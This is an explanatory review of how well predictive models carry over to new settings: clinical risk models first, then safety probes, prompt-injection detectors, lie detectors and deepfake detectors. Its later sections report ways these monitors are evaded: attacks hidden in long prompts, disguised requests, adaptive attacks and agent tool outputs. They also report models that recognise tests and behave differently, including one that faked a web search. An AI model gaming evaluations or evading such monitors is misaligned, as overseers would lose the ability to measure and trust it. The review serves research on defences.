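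But the two tasks also use different measures. The score for deaths is based on AUC and ignores the alarm threshold, whereas the sepsis score rewards timely alarms and penalizes false or missed ones. A model can rank patients well at the new hospital system and still lose much of the sepsis score by raising alarms too early or too often. The sepsis models for the new hospital system were also trained on fewer patients (20,336 instead of 32,268). The table therefore doesn't show that sepsis models are inherently harder to transfer, but it does show that a developer can't assume the reassuring result for deaths applies to a model that must decide when to raise an alarm.

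### Patients unlike those in the training data

A model's score at a hospital depends partly on which patients the hospital treats. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, tried to separate this effect from faults in the model. They studied 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new heart valve through a catheter, and predicted which would die within 30 days. They left out each hospital in turn and set aside a fifth of the patients from the other four for ordinary validation.

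To measure how unusual each patient was, the researchers used an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a record and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on patients from the four development hospitals, it reconstructs the records of similar patients well and those of unusual patients badly. They scored the predictions by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower scores are better.

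At four of the five hospitals, the left-out score was worse than the ordinary one. The researchers then gave more weight to patients who resembled those at the development hospitals. The gap shrank or disappeared at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, which suggests that the model was sound but the patients were different. The gap remained at Hospital 5, where 2.7% of patients died, compared with 3.4% at the other four. Weighting raised Hospital 5's rate only to 2.8%. Similar patients may have had different outcomes there, which weighting by patient characteristics cannot correct.

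How to interpret a bad score depends on where the model will be used. At Hospital 4, the error rose steeply only among the tenth of patients who were least like the development patients. The four development hospitals could reasonably keep using the model if they flagged such patients, but Hospital 4 can't dismiss them as unusual because it has to treat them.

The Brier score of a whole hospital is the average of its groups' scores, weighted by their size:

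hospital's score = (share familiar × score for familiar patients) + (share unfamiliar × score for unfamiliar patients)

Suppose the score is 0.025 for familiar patients and 0.060 for unfamiliar ones. The overall score would be 0.0285 at a hospital where 10% of patients are unfamiliar and 0.039 at one where 40% are unfamiliar. A company could therefore use unlabelled records to adjust its forecast for a new hospital, as long as the error within each group stays the same. The results from Hospital 5 suggest that it may not.

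The size of these effects is uncertain for two reasons. First, the Brier score tends to be worse where more patients die. Predicting the true death rate for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.029 if 3% die and 0.090 if 10% die, so predictions for unusual patients could score worse just because those patients are sicker. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also found differences in AUC, which is less open to this objection. Second, each hospital had only about 45 to 81 deaths, so the result for a tenth of its patients may rest on a handful of them.

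### Models adopted before outside tests

Some well-known disappointments provide little evidence about leave-one-hospital-out validation, because nobody had published a leave-one-hospital-out score for those models beforehand. One example is the original sepsis model that Epic released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside audit in 2021, and other audits followed. Wong and colleagues summarize these audits as finding that the model ranked patients poorly and gave inaccurate probabilities.

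They list several possible causes, including the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so this could be a shortcut like the chest tube. Validation that left out one hospital at a time would probably have missed it, because doctors do this everywhere. Moor and colleagues removed antibiotics and other treatments from their data for this reason. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends checking whether the information behind a model's score will exist when staff most need the prediction.

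Duke University Hospital also began using a sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, before anyone had shown that it worked elsewhere. Its developers acknowledge in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that they had studied only one centre. According to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, researchers later tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in another health system. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* describes its performance across health systems as strong, but adds that such results are uncommon. The original Epic model went into use with similar gaps in its evidence, but did not perform well elsewhere.

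The pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues are a different case, because their performance drop in Indiana appeared in a test on stored images, before any hospital relied on them. Outside tests are meant to find such drops before deployment.

### What no held-out dataset contains

All the held-out scores above measure how well a model handles a change in data. A new hospital may also change how staff collect the data and what they do with the prediction. For a model that raises alarms, roughly,

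share of cases helped = share with a usable prediction × share of those that the model catches × share of alerts that staff act on in time

A held-out dataset usually estimates only the middle term. Epic's new model shows how much the first term can matter. Its predictions in the first hour are unreliable without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. At the threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases, the model catches about 54% of all cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Raising Michigan's figure might require faster lab results rather than a better model.

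Google's software for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes had a similar problem in Thailand. Google had tested it on stored photographs from Thai patients. In a 2020 study of its use in Thai clinics, Emma Beede and colleagues found that it rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade. Nurses often had to take the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly. Leaving out one clinic at a time can't reveal this problem if the dataset contains only photographs that someone was able to grade.

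The problem also occurs in well-equipped hospitals. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, ran three models on heart X-ray videos at the Montreal Heart Institute. Of 607 attempted analyses, 92 failed, all because the file contained no suitable video. In a live test on 207 patients at two hospitals, one of the models, which estimates how well the heart pumps, had reached an AUC of 0.84 for detecting reduced function. That figure can't include patients whose files had no suitable video.

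A hospital can find such failures with a *silent trial*, in which the model runs on current patients but staff don't see its output. Kadoury and colleagues require one before any model's results reach doctors. But a silent trial can't show how people will use the output. In a live test of another of their models, which grades the right side of the heart, AI assistance raised cardiologists' accuracy from 72.1% to 77.6% and medical students' from 43.5% to 64.0%. The students improved by about four times as many percentage points, though both groups used the same model with the same AUC. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) recommends comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together, so that developers don't credit the AI with an improvement that came from the staff or a new routine.

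Once staff respond to a model, its accuracy also becomes harder to measure. An alert that leads to early treatment and prevents sepsis counts as a false alarm. An alert can also count as a success because it led a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, after which the patient may meet the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues checked for this second effect by comparing sepsis rates before and after the hospitals began using the new model, and found no significant change. The hospitals had already used alerts from the old model, so the new one changed the routine less than a first sepsis alert would have.

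## Language-model safeguards on data they were not trained on

Companies that run language models often screen incoming prompts with a classifier. They train it on attacks already collected, but after deployment it must also handle attacks, users and tasks that are missing from its training data. A dataset left out of training can stand in for this new material, much as a left-out hospital can stand in for a new one.

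A *probe* is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that uses a language model's *activations* to estimate whether a prompt is an attack. Activations are the long list of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) when it processes the prompt. The model computes them anyway, so a probe adds very little computation.

No single source covers every kind of attack, so researchers pool many datasets. Some contain *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Others contain *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker hides in an email, a web page or other material the model will read. Harmless prompts come from other sources, such as archives of office email. Many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can classify a prompt correctly by recognizing which dataset it came from, as the pneumonia networks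 did with hospitals.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Max Fomin of the security company Zenity measured the effect in *When Benchmarks Lie*. He collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks, and trained probes on the activations of four language models. He merged two similar datasets, which left 17 to hold out one at a time.

With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the probe's AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets. This means it scored a random attack below a random harmless prompt 0.4% of the time on datasets represented in its training data and 8.8% of the time on new ones. Across the four models, AUC was 0.080 to 0.165 lower on held-out datasets than in ordinary cross-validation.

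Ordinary testing also did not show which datasets would be difficult when left out of training. On the six datasets with official test sets, the probe's accuracy was between 80% and 99.5% when it had trained on the same source. Leaving the source out lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on one dataset and 25.4 on another. The difficult datasets also differed between models. On InjecAgent, a collection of injections placed in the output of software tools, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, detected none.

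These are the 17 held-out accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B:

| What the dataset contains | Accuracy when held out (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Only attacks (6 datasets) | 42.8, 55.8, 71.4, 79.4, 90.8, 98.9 | 73.2 |
| Only harmless prompts (5) | 82.6, 92.4, 95.1, 98.0, 99.6 | 93.5 |
| Both (6) | 63.1, 69.1, 77.7, 77.8, 78.6, 96.7 | 77.2 |

The mean is 80.6% and the standard deviation is 16.4 points. If the datasets were independent draws from one population, the mean would be known to within about 8 points. But the earlier variance formula for a new domain gives a 95% interval of 81 ± 36 for an eighteenth dataset, which runs from about 45% to the ceiling of 100%. Little of this spread is due to chance, because even the smallest dataset has 400 prompts.

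That interval mixes missed attacks with false alarms. For a new collection of only attacks, the six relevant scores give a range from about 14% to 100%. These intervals assume a normal distribution, which fits poorly so close to 100%. Even so, an engineer with results from 17 datasets can roughly estimate the probe's average performance but can predict very little about how it will do on the next dataset.

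The datasets also aren't independent of each other. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of plainly harmful requests, so holding out one leaves a similar dataset in the training data. When Fomin held out both at once, accuracy on them fell by a further 26.5 points, to 44.6%. Accuracy on a held-out dataset can therefore greatly overestimate accuracy on a new kind of attack.

### Does the probe learn the source?

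The information needed for a shortcut was available, since a separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from. Its accuracy reached 89.1% on the raw activations and 96.6% on features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses activations as a large number of features, only a few of them active at once.

That doesn't prove that the probe used it. Fomin looked for features whose weight in the classifier collapsed or changed sign when one dataset was removed from the training data. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 did. But deleting all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much of the same information, so he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. A held-out dataset can also contain unfamiliar attacks, so a probe that ignored the source might still do worse on it.

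In a different experiment, he found the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, removed them and retrained the probe. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy should have risen if the directions had carried only a shortcut. Among individual datasets, it rose by 21.4 points on a collection of email attacks and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The signs of a dataset and the signs of an attack seem to overlap, which would make it hard to remove one without damaging the other.

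This was one of seven remedies he tried. The others included training the probe against an adversary that guesses the dataset, giving small datasets more weight, balancing the kinds of attack, and deleting suspect features. They changed held-out accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. This does not prove that no remedy works, since he tuned them only moderately and one of them, balancing attacks with harmless prompts, was already part of the standard recipe.

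In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) later did somewhat better by following the user's prompt with a short instruction to classify it and applying the probe at the end of that instruction. On average over nine held-out datasets with attacks, this raised the AUC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, though they don't claim to have closed the gap. Asking the model to sort prompts into meaningless classes "A" and "B" worked about as well as naming the classes "malicious" and "benign".

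*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of shortcuts by changing the prompts instead of the probe. The researchers had a language model replace the harmful part of each attack but keep the phrasing, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B that had scored 99.5% on data similar to its training data classified 79% of the harmless rewrites of AdvBench as malicious. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, it classified only 4% as malicious. The probe had evidently learned how attackers in that dataset word their requests.

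Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset of attacks and one of harmless prompts, which makes the shortcut as easy as possible to learn. Their probes on Llama-3.1-8B detected 15% or 42% of AdvBench when trained on a different set of attacks. Fomin's probe, trained on all his other datasets, detected 91%. The two studies differ in other details, and Fomin's training data included HarmBench, but training on a wider range of sources probably helps a good deal.

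Safeguards other than probes have the same problem. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100.0% accuracy for a text classifier on a random split and 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to three types missing from training. In the random split, 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest on public benchmark prompts, at 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on 145 newly written ones. Granite Guardian lost only 6.5 points.

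### From chat to agents with tools

All 17 of Fomin's datasets were available when he built his collection, but a company may move its safeguard to a use that none of its datasets resembles. For example, it may apply the safeguard to an *agent*, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a calendar or a bank's payment system. The safeguard then has to process what those tools return, which looks more like a database record than a chat message.

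In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen released detectors of prompt injections on two simulated agent environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Both come with a list of the correct tool calls for each task. Running those calls without a language model gave outputs that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data and ran the calls again. The table compares the results with those on BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks inside emails, tables and programming answers. Each figure is the percentage of attacks caught when the threshold is set so that 1% of harmless inputs raise an alarm.

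| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1 | 2.1 | 52.7 |
| Sheltron | 57.2 | 20.1 | 95.2 |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 |
| Prismor | 4.0 | 72.2 | 15.2 |

Someone who chose a detector by its BIPIA results would have picked PIGuard, which misses nearly every attack in AgentDojo. Across all fifteen detectors, Kendall's τ between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, so about half of the pairs kept their order, as they would by chance. Even between the two agent environments, τ was only 0.28. The detectors' ranking by false-alarm rate was more consistent between those environments, with a correlation of 0.67, although false alarms on ordinary text didn't predict that ranking. At its default setting, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, including a message that confirmed a password change. If every alarm stopped the task, PIGuard would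 have stopped 60% of the tasks.

PIGuard may have done so well on BIPIA because its published training data include 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, though none of the attacks that Liu used for testing. The data also contain 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs with an attack text from its training data and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine, so having seen the words of an attack did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs had trained on injections inside documents and tool responses, and a search of its public sources found none of the test attacks.

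So a company that holds out chat datasets one by one would learn little about how its detector handles tool outputs. It would learn more by holding out a dataset of tool outputs or running Liu's replay on its own agent. But both environments are simulations, and Liu chose where to place the attacks in τ-bench, so the exact detection rates may differ on a real agent.

Chat safeguards also transferred poorly to agents in other tests. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, flagged 85% of violations in a curated set but only 54% of AgentDojo's prompt injections, with a similar false-alarm rate. *AgentDoG* (2026) found that the guard model ShieldGemma caught fewer than 10% of unsafe agent runs on some tests.

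Training a safeguard on agent data doesn't guarantee good judgments either, because judging whole runs and judging single actions are different tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard that was better than its base model at judging whole runs but worse at judging individual steps. In *OSGuard* (2026), the best guardrail judged 79.9% of single computer actions correctly. Without the guardrail, an agent completed 37.8% of its tasks unsafely. Adding it reduced that share only modestly and didn't raise the share completed safely.

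### From short prompts to long ones

Some failures have causes simple enough to work out in advance. Suppose a probe scores every token and flags the prompt as an attack if the average score is positive. Each token of a 100-token attack scores +5, and every other token scores −1. If the prompt contains 50 other tokens, the average is (500 − 50)/150 = +3, and the probe catches the attack. If the same attack appears in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses it.

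In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe running into this problem at Google DeepMind while building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations because long ones made training 22 times as expensive. They then tested the probes on harmful requests hidden in large amounts of program code.

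| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Harmless long prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Average with learned weights | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Learned weights, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

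Judging a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens stops long text from diluting the attack, but any one of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a long harmless prompt can then cause a false alarm. Using the highest-scoring window of ten tokens is a compromise, and it performed nearly as well as the probe trained on long prompts.

The probe with learned weights and the one with windows perform almost equally well on short attacks, but on long prompts one misses 88% of attacks and the other 3%. A company could hold out fifty datasets of short prompts and still have no good reason to prefer either probe. Kramár and colleagues found the difference because they suspected that length would matter and built a test for it. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

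The window probe missed 26% of the test attacks in which the harmful purpose emerges over several turns, even though it had trained on conversations of this kind.

### Lie detectors

Researchers also build probes to detect when a model is lying, but it is harder to decide what their training data should contain. The probes in *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) were over 90% accurate at separating deceptive from honest arguments written by larger reasoning models, which is only one kind of deception. Researchers often make training data by telling a model to be honest in some conversations and deceptive in others, so a probe could learn to recognize the instruction instead of the lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier probes on answers that a model gave while playing characters who contradict the facts. It points out that training sets differ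 in how well they separate lying from other concepts that accompany it, and that some probes presented as deception detectors are trained to detect false statements instead.

Testing across datasets is becoming common in this field, but information from the test datasets can still influence which probe is chosen. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on simple true and false statements and tested them on ten separate deception datasets. It selected the single best probe using 50 examples from each of three of these datasets. That probe's results on the other seven are therefore a better guide to how it would perform on an unfamiliar kind of deception.

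A detector with a good AUC can also be of little use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results in agents' work had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at 1%. An agent may take hundreds of turns in one task, so the stricter threshold could be the only practical one.

### From test prompts to real traffic

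Thresholds can produce more false alarms when the harmless prompts change. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read the internal signals of four older open models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the model. At a million harmless prompts a day, that would be 116,000 to 272,000 false alarms instead of the planned 50,000.

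Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the false alarm rate back to about 5%, but the detector then missed more attacks. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate across twelve families of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The detection rate was only 11.4% for one family, which adds a string of characters to the request, even though the AUC for that family was 0.942. Scores for these attacks were bunched just below the threshold, and allowing 7.6% false alarms instead of 5.4% would have caught all of them.

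Thresholds carried over better between two collections of real prompts than from Dolly to either, so a modest sample of real traffic is more useful for setting a threshold than another curated dataset. But the sample can't show whether the detector will catch new attacks, which soon appear in live use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that the company Sangfor put into service on March 30, 2026, after training it on about 200,000 examples. By the end of June, its developers had identified six kinds of threat that got past it. Three were disguises, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, and three were subjects that the training data hadn't covered, such as help with gambling. Testing on left-out datasets might have warned Sangfor about unfamiliar disguises in general, but not about a subject that nobody had labelled as harmful.

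The closest equivalent to the hospital studies that compared stored records with live use is an OpenAI study of the language model's own behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the replies and compared these rates with those in real traffic after release.

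They also checked OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by at least half, those tests correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 54% of the time, which is close to chance. The simulation was right 92% of the time on the same behaviours. It did less well at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it beat a guess of no change in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better than that guess's.

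The largest error was for a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues measured separately how much error came from using old conversations and how much came from imperfectly copying the real system, including its tools. With a perfect copy, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The old conversations were a reasonable sample of later ones, and most of the error came from testing the model in a slightly different system.

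Outside testers don't have OpenAI's traffic, so the researchers repeated the predictions with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The rates predicted from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those predicted from recent private traffic. WildChat gave a usable rough estimate for ordinary chat, but the researchers did not test whether public data would work as well for agents.

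## Attackers and models that respond to being tested

Forecasts that treat the next domain as a random draw from the same population as the held-out domains fail against an *adaptive attacker*, someone who studies a defence and chooses inputs to defeat it. The attacker picks the deployment domain after the company has fixed its model, and picks it because the model does badly there, so the held-out domains and the next one are not interchangeable. Treating the next domain as a random draw can be reasonable for a tumour classifier, because a hospital doesn't choose its scanner to confuse the model.

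Even without an attacker, a language model can cause a related problem if it behaves differently when it recognizes a test, because every held-out test set then differs from deployment in the same way.

### Average error and worst-case error

Suppose a safeguard catches a share dₖ of the attacks of type k, and type k makes up a fixed share pₖ of all attacks. Then

average detection rate = Σ pₖdₖ

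worst-case detection rate = min dₖ

An attacker who knows which type of attack is caught least often can send only that type, and the company then gets the detection rate for that type instead of the average. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, which left out one dataset of prompts at a time, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught an average of 73% of attacks over the six datasets that contain only attacks. An attacker who sent only prompts from HarmBench, the dataset where the probe did worst, would be caught 43% of the time. A new kind of attack could be caught even less often.

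The average and the worst case can favour different safeguards. A small neural network trained on the same activations averaged 70% on the six datasets, lower than the probe, but in the worst case, HarmBench, it caught 45% of prompts, two points more than the probe. With 400 prompts, that two-point difference could easily be chance.

Adding more held-out datasets makes the average more precise, but it can only lower the minimum. Suppose a company has tested K types of attack, and an attacker tries m new ones drawn at random from the same population. If no two types have the same detection rate, the chance that at least one new type does better against the safeguard than all the tested ones is

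m/(K + m)

With six tested types, the chance is 14% for one new type, 50% for six and 90% for 54. This attacker is only guessing, and one who learns from each failure should need fewer tries. But the company can block an account after a few failed attempts.

Different safeguards also have different weak points. *When Benchmarks Lie* compares the percentage of prompts flagged by its probe, set to a strict threshold, with the percentages flagged by two classifiers released by Meta.

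| Kind of prompt | PromptGuard 2 | Llama Guard | Probe, on held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | 36.7 | 97.4 | 64.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 28.9 | 59.5 |
| Injections hidden in other material | 37.3 | 27.4 | 53.1 |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100.0 | 15.2 | 68.7 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

An attacker who knew that a company used Llama Guard would avoid plainly harmful requests, which it was trained to catch. Running Llama Guard and the probe together would catch at least 97.4% of those requests and flag at most 6.7% of harmless prompts. But the lowest guaranteed detection rate across the four kinds of attack would still be 53.1%, the probe's rate for hidden injections.

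### Leaving out types of attack

A developer can leave whole types of attack out of training to test whether a detector has learned anything that applies to new ones. Some of the most encouraging results come from detectors of fake faces. *Can a World Model Predict a Deepfake Video?* (Gupta, Mandloi and colleagues, 2026) compares ten detectors on videos from eight face-swapping programs that were not used in their training. The average AUC ranged from 0.844 for a detector from 2022 to 0.983 for one from 2026. The 2026 detector reached 0.965 even on the program it handled worst, so robustness carried over to new programs that do the same job.

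Audio detectors also do well on a test of this kind. The test set of ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech, includes fakes from algorithms absent from the training set. In *DetectZoo* (2026), all six detectors built for the task had an AUC above 0.978 on a sample of ASVspoof 2019. But *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) classes the test set as "in-family" because its recording conditions and attack families also appear in the training data. A high score there is evidence of how well a detector handles new algorithms from a familiar family. The review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues more generally that the word "generalization" is useful only when researchers state which shift they measured.

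Missed fakes seem harder to predict than false alarms. The detector in *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (2026) recognized more than 92% of real videos on new datasets in all but one case, while the share of fakes it caught varied widely. A plausible reason is that forgers keep changing their tools, while people who film real events have no reason to evade a detector. The pattern doesn't hold for every safeguard. In tests by Liu and by Tehabsim and colleagues, harmless tool outputs and real users' prompts raised many more false alarms than expected.

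The evidence for language-model safeguards is less encouraging. Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues tested a probe called TaskTracker on held-out types of attack, but *When Benchmarks Lie* points out that the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Fomin's probe did much worse on AdvBench and HarmBench when neither was in its training data.

None of these tests includes an opponent who responds to the defence. According to *When Benchmarks Lie*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and argued that fixed tests overstate robustness.

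### Fake media in circulation

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors of fake media on material from outside the laboratory. They gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024 as possible fakes, on social media or on a detection website. They first ran open detectors on this material, then fine-tuned each detector on 60% of it and tested the detector on the rest. The table gives the AUC of nine detectors.

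| Detector | Original benchmark | Circulating material | Circulating material, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN (video) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow (video) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AASIST (audio) | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 (audio) | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 (audio) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| UFD (images) | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE (images) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
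| NPR (images) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Without fine-tuning, most of the detectors performed close to chance. The benchmark for all three audio detectors was the ASVspoof test set, which includes held-out algorithms, so near-perfect scores on unseen algorithms did not predict poor performance on circulating audio.

The material was probably harder than average, because people tend to submit items they can't judge themselves. The audio results need extra caution because the labelling favours detectors that resemble commercial ones. When no outside source settled whether a clip was fake, the labellers called it fake only if they heard signs of it and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

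Newer video detectors show a similar gap. Gupta and colleagues report results for five detectors from 2025 and 2026, all trained on FaceForensics++, a collection from 2019. The detectors' AUCs were between 0.75 and 0.96 on other laboratory and web collections, but between 0.57 and 0.66 on the circulating videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024. Effort, one of the five, averaged 0.94 on the eight unseen face-swapping programs, 0.89 on four unseen collections, and 0.66 on the circulating videos. Its score fell as the test data became less similar to the training data, and even its average on the unseen collections was more than 0.20 above its AUC on the circulating videos.

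Better training closes part of the gap. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, tuned the approach behind UFD more carefully and raised its accuracy on the images from 63% to 81%, close to the 82% of the best commercial detector. However, they fine-tuned the model on part of the 2024 material and tested it on the rest, which is something like ordinary validation, so the result is weak evidence about how well it would detect fakes from later tools.

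Detectors also do poorly on other collections. In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents on social media. Among detectors from universities and governments, the best AUC was 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos. Paid detectors generally did better, but simple edits weakened many of the tools, especially on video. In *EchoFake* (2025), three audio detectors had an average error rate of 48% on a test set that includes speech replayed through a loudspeaker. Part of that error may come from the test's definition of fake, which includes replays of genuine speech. *VendorBench-100* (2026) calls the overall evidence on whether laboratory accuracy carries over to real-world data "consistently discouraging".

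Most people who made these fakes were probably not trying to beat these particular detectors, so the drops reflect new tools, subjects and processing more than deliberate evasion. A determined attacker could fool the detectors more often by copying whatever they miss. For example, Chandra and colleagues found that background music raised fine-tuned audio detectors' miss rate on fakes by 26 percentage points.

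### When a model recognizes a test

Developers also test how often a language model itself misbehaves, and the model may be able to tell that it is in a test. Let t be the share of test conversations that the model takes for tests, and u the share of real conversations that it takes for tests. Let a be its rate of misbehaviour when it takes a conversation for a test, and b its rate otherwise. Then

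misbehaviour in tests = ta + (1 − t)b

misbehaviour in use = ua + (1 − u)b

Suppose t is 99%, u is 5%, a is 0.1% and b is 2%. The model then misbehaves in 0.12% of test conversations and 1.9% of real ones, about 16 times as many. Leaving out one test suite at a time would give 0.12% every time, because the model recognizes them all as tests. The signs of a test are present in every suite, like a chest tube that accompanies the diagnosis at all four hospitals. Adding more suites of the same kind would only make the wrong forecast look more certain.

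This matters only if the model can recognize tests and behaves differently when it does. Models' ability to recognize tests is well documented. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues in which the best of nine leading models told test transcripts from real ones with an AUC of 0.83, or 0.95 for transcripts from agents. *EvalDetectBench* introduces a newer set of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, on which twelve models had AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each company's family, the newest model scored highest.

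Those figures come from asking a model directly whether a transcript is a test, so they measure what it can do when prompted, which may be more than it does unprompted. The results also depend on the model that wrote the transcripts, which accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like the judging models found real conversations. All the judges found conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like.

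There is less evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, but it suggests that it does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open models all represent tests and real use differently in their activations. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers strengthened or removed such signals and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

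### Tests built from real traffic

One response is to build tests from real use so that they resemble it. Williams and colleagues had a new model continue old conversations, and measured how recognizable this simulation was. They used GPT-5.2 to generate the replies, then asked separate copies of it to judge whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the reasoning of the copy that wrote the replies for statements that it was in an alignment test.

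| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 0% |

*Scheming* means covertly pursuing a goal the developer did not intend, and *reward hacking* means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The judges mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, so modest changes could make some ordinary tests harder to recognize. But the simulation came close to real traffic on both measures without anyone having to find and remove each sign.

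Agents are harder to simulate because they read files and use tools whose contents change. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, then asked a third to pick the real conversation from pairs containing one real and one simulated conversation. At first, the third model wrongly picked the simulated conversation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original conversation, the matching program code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

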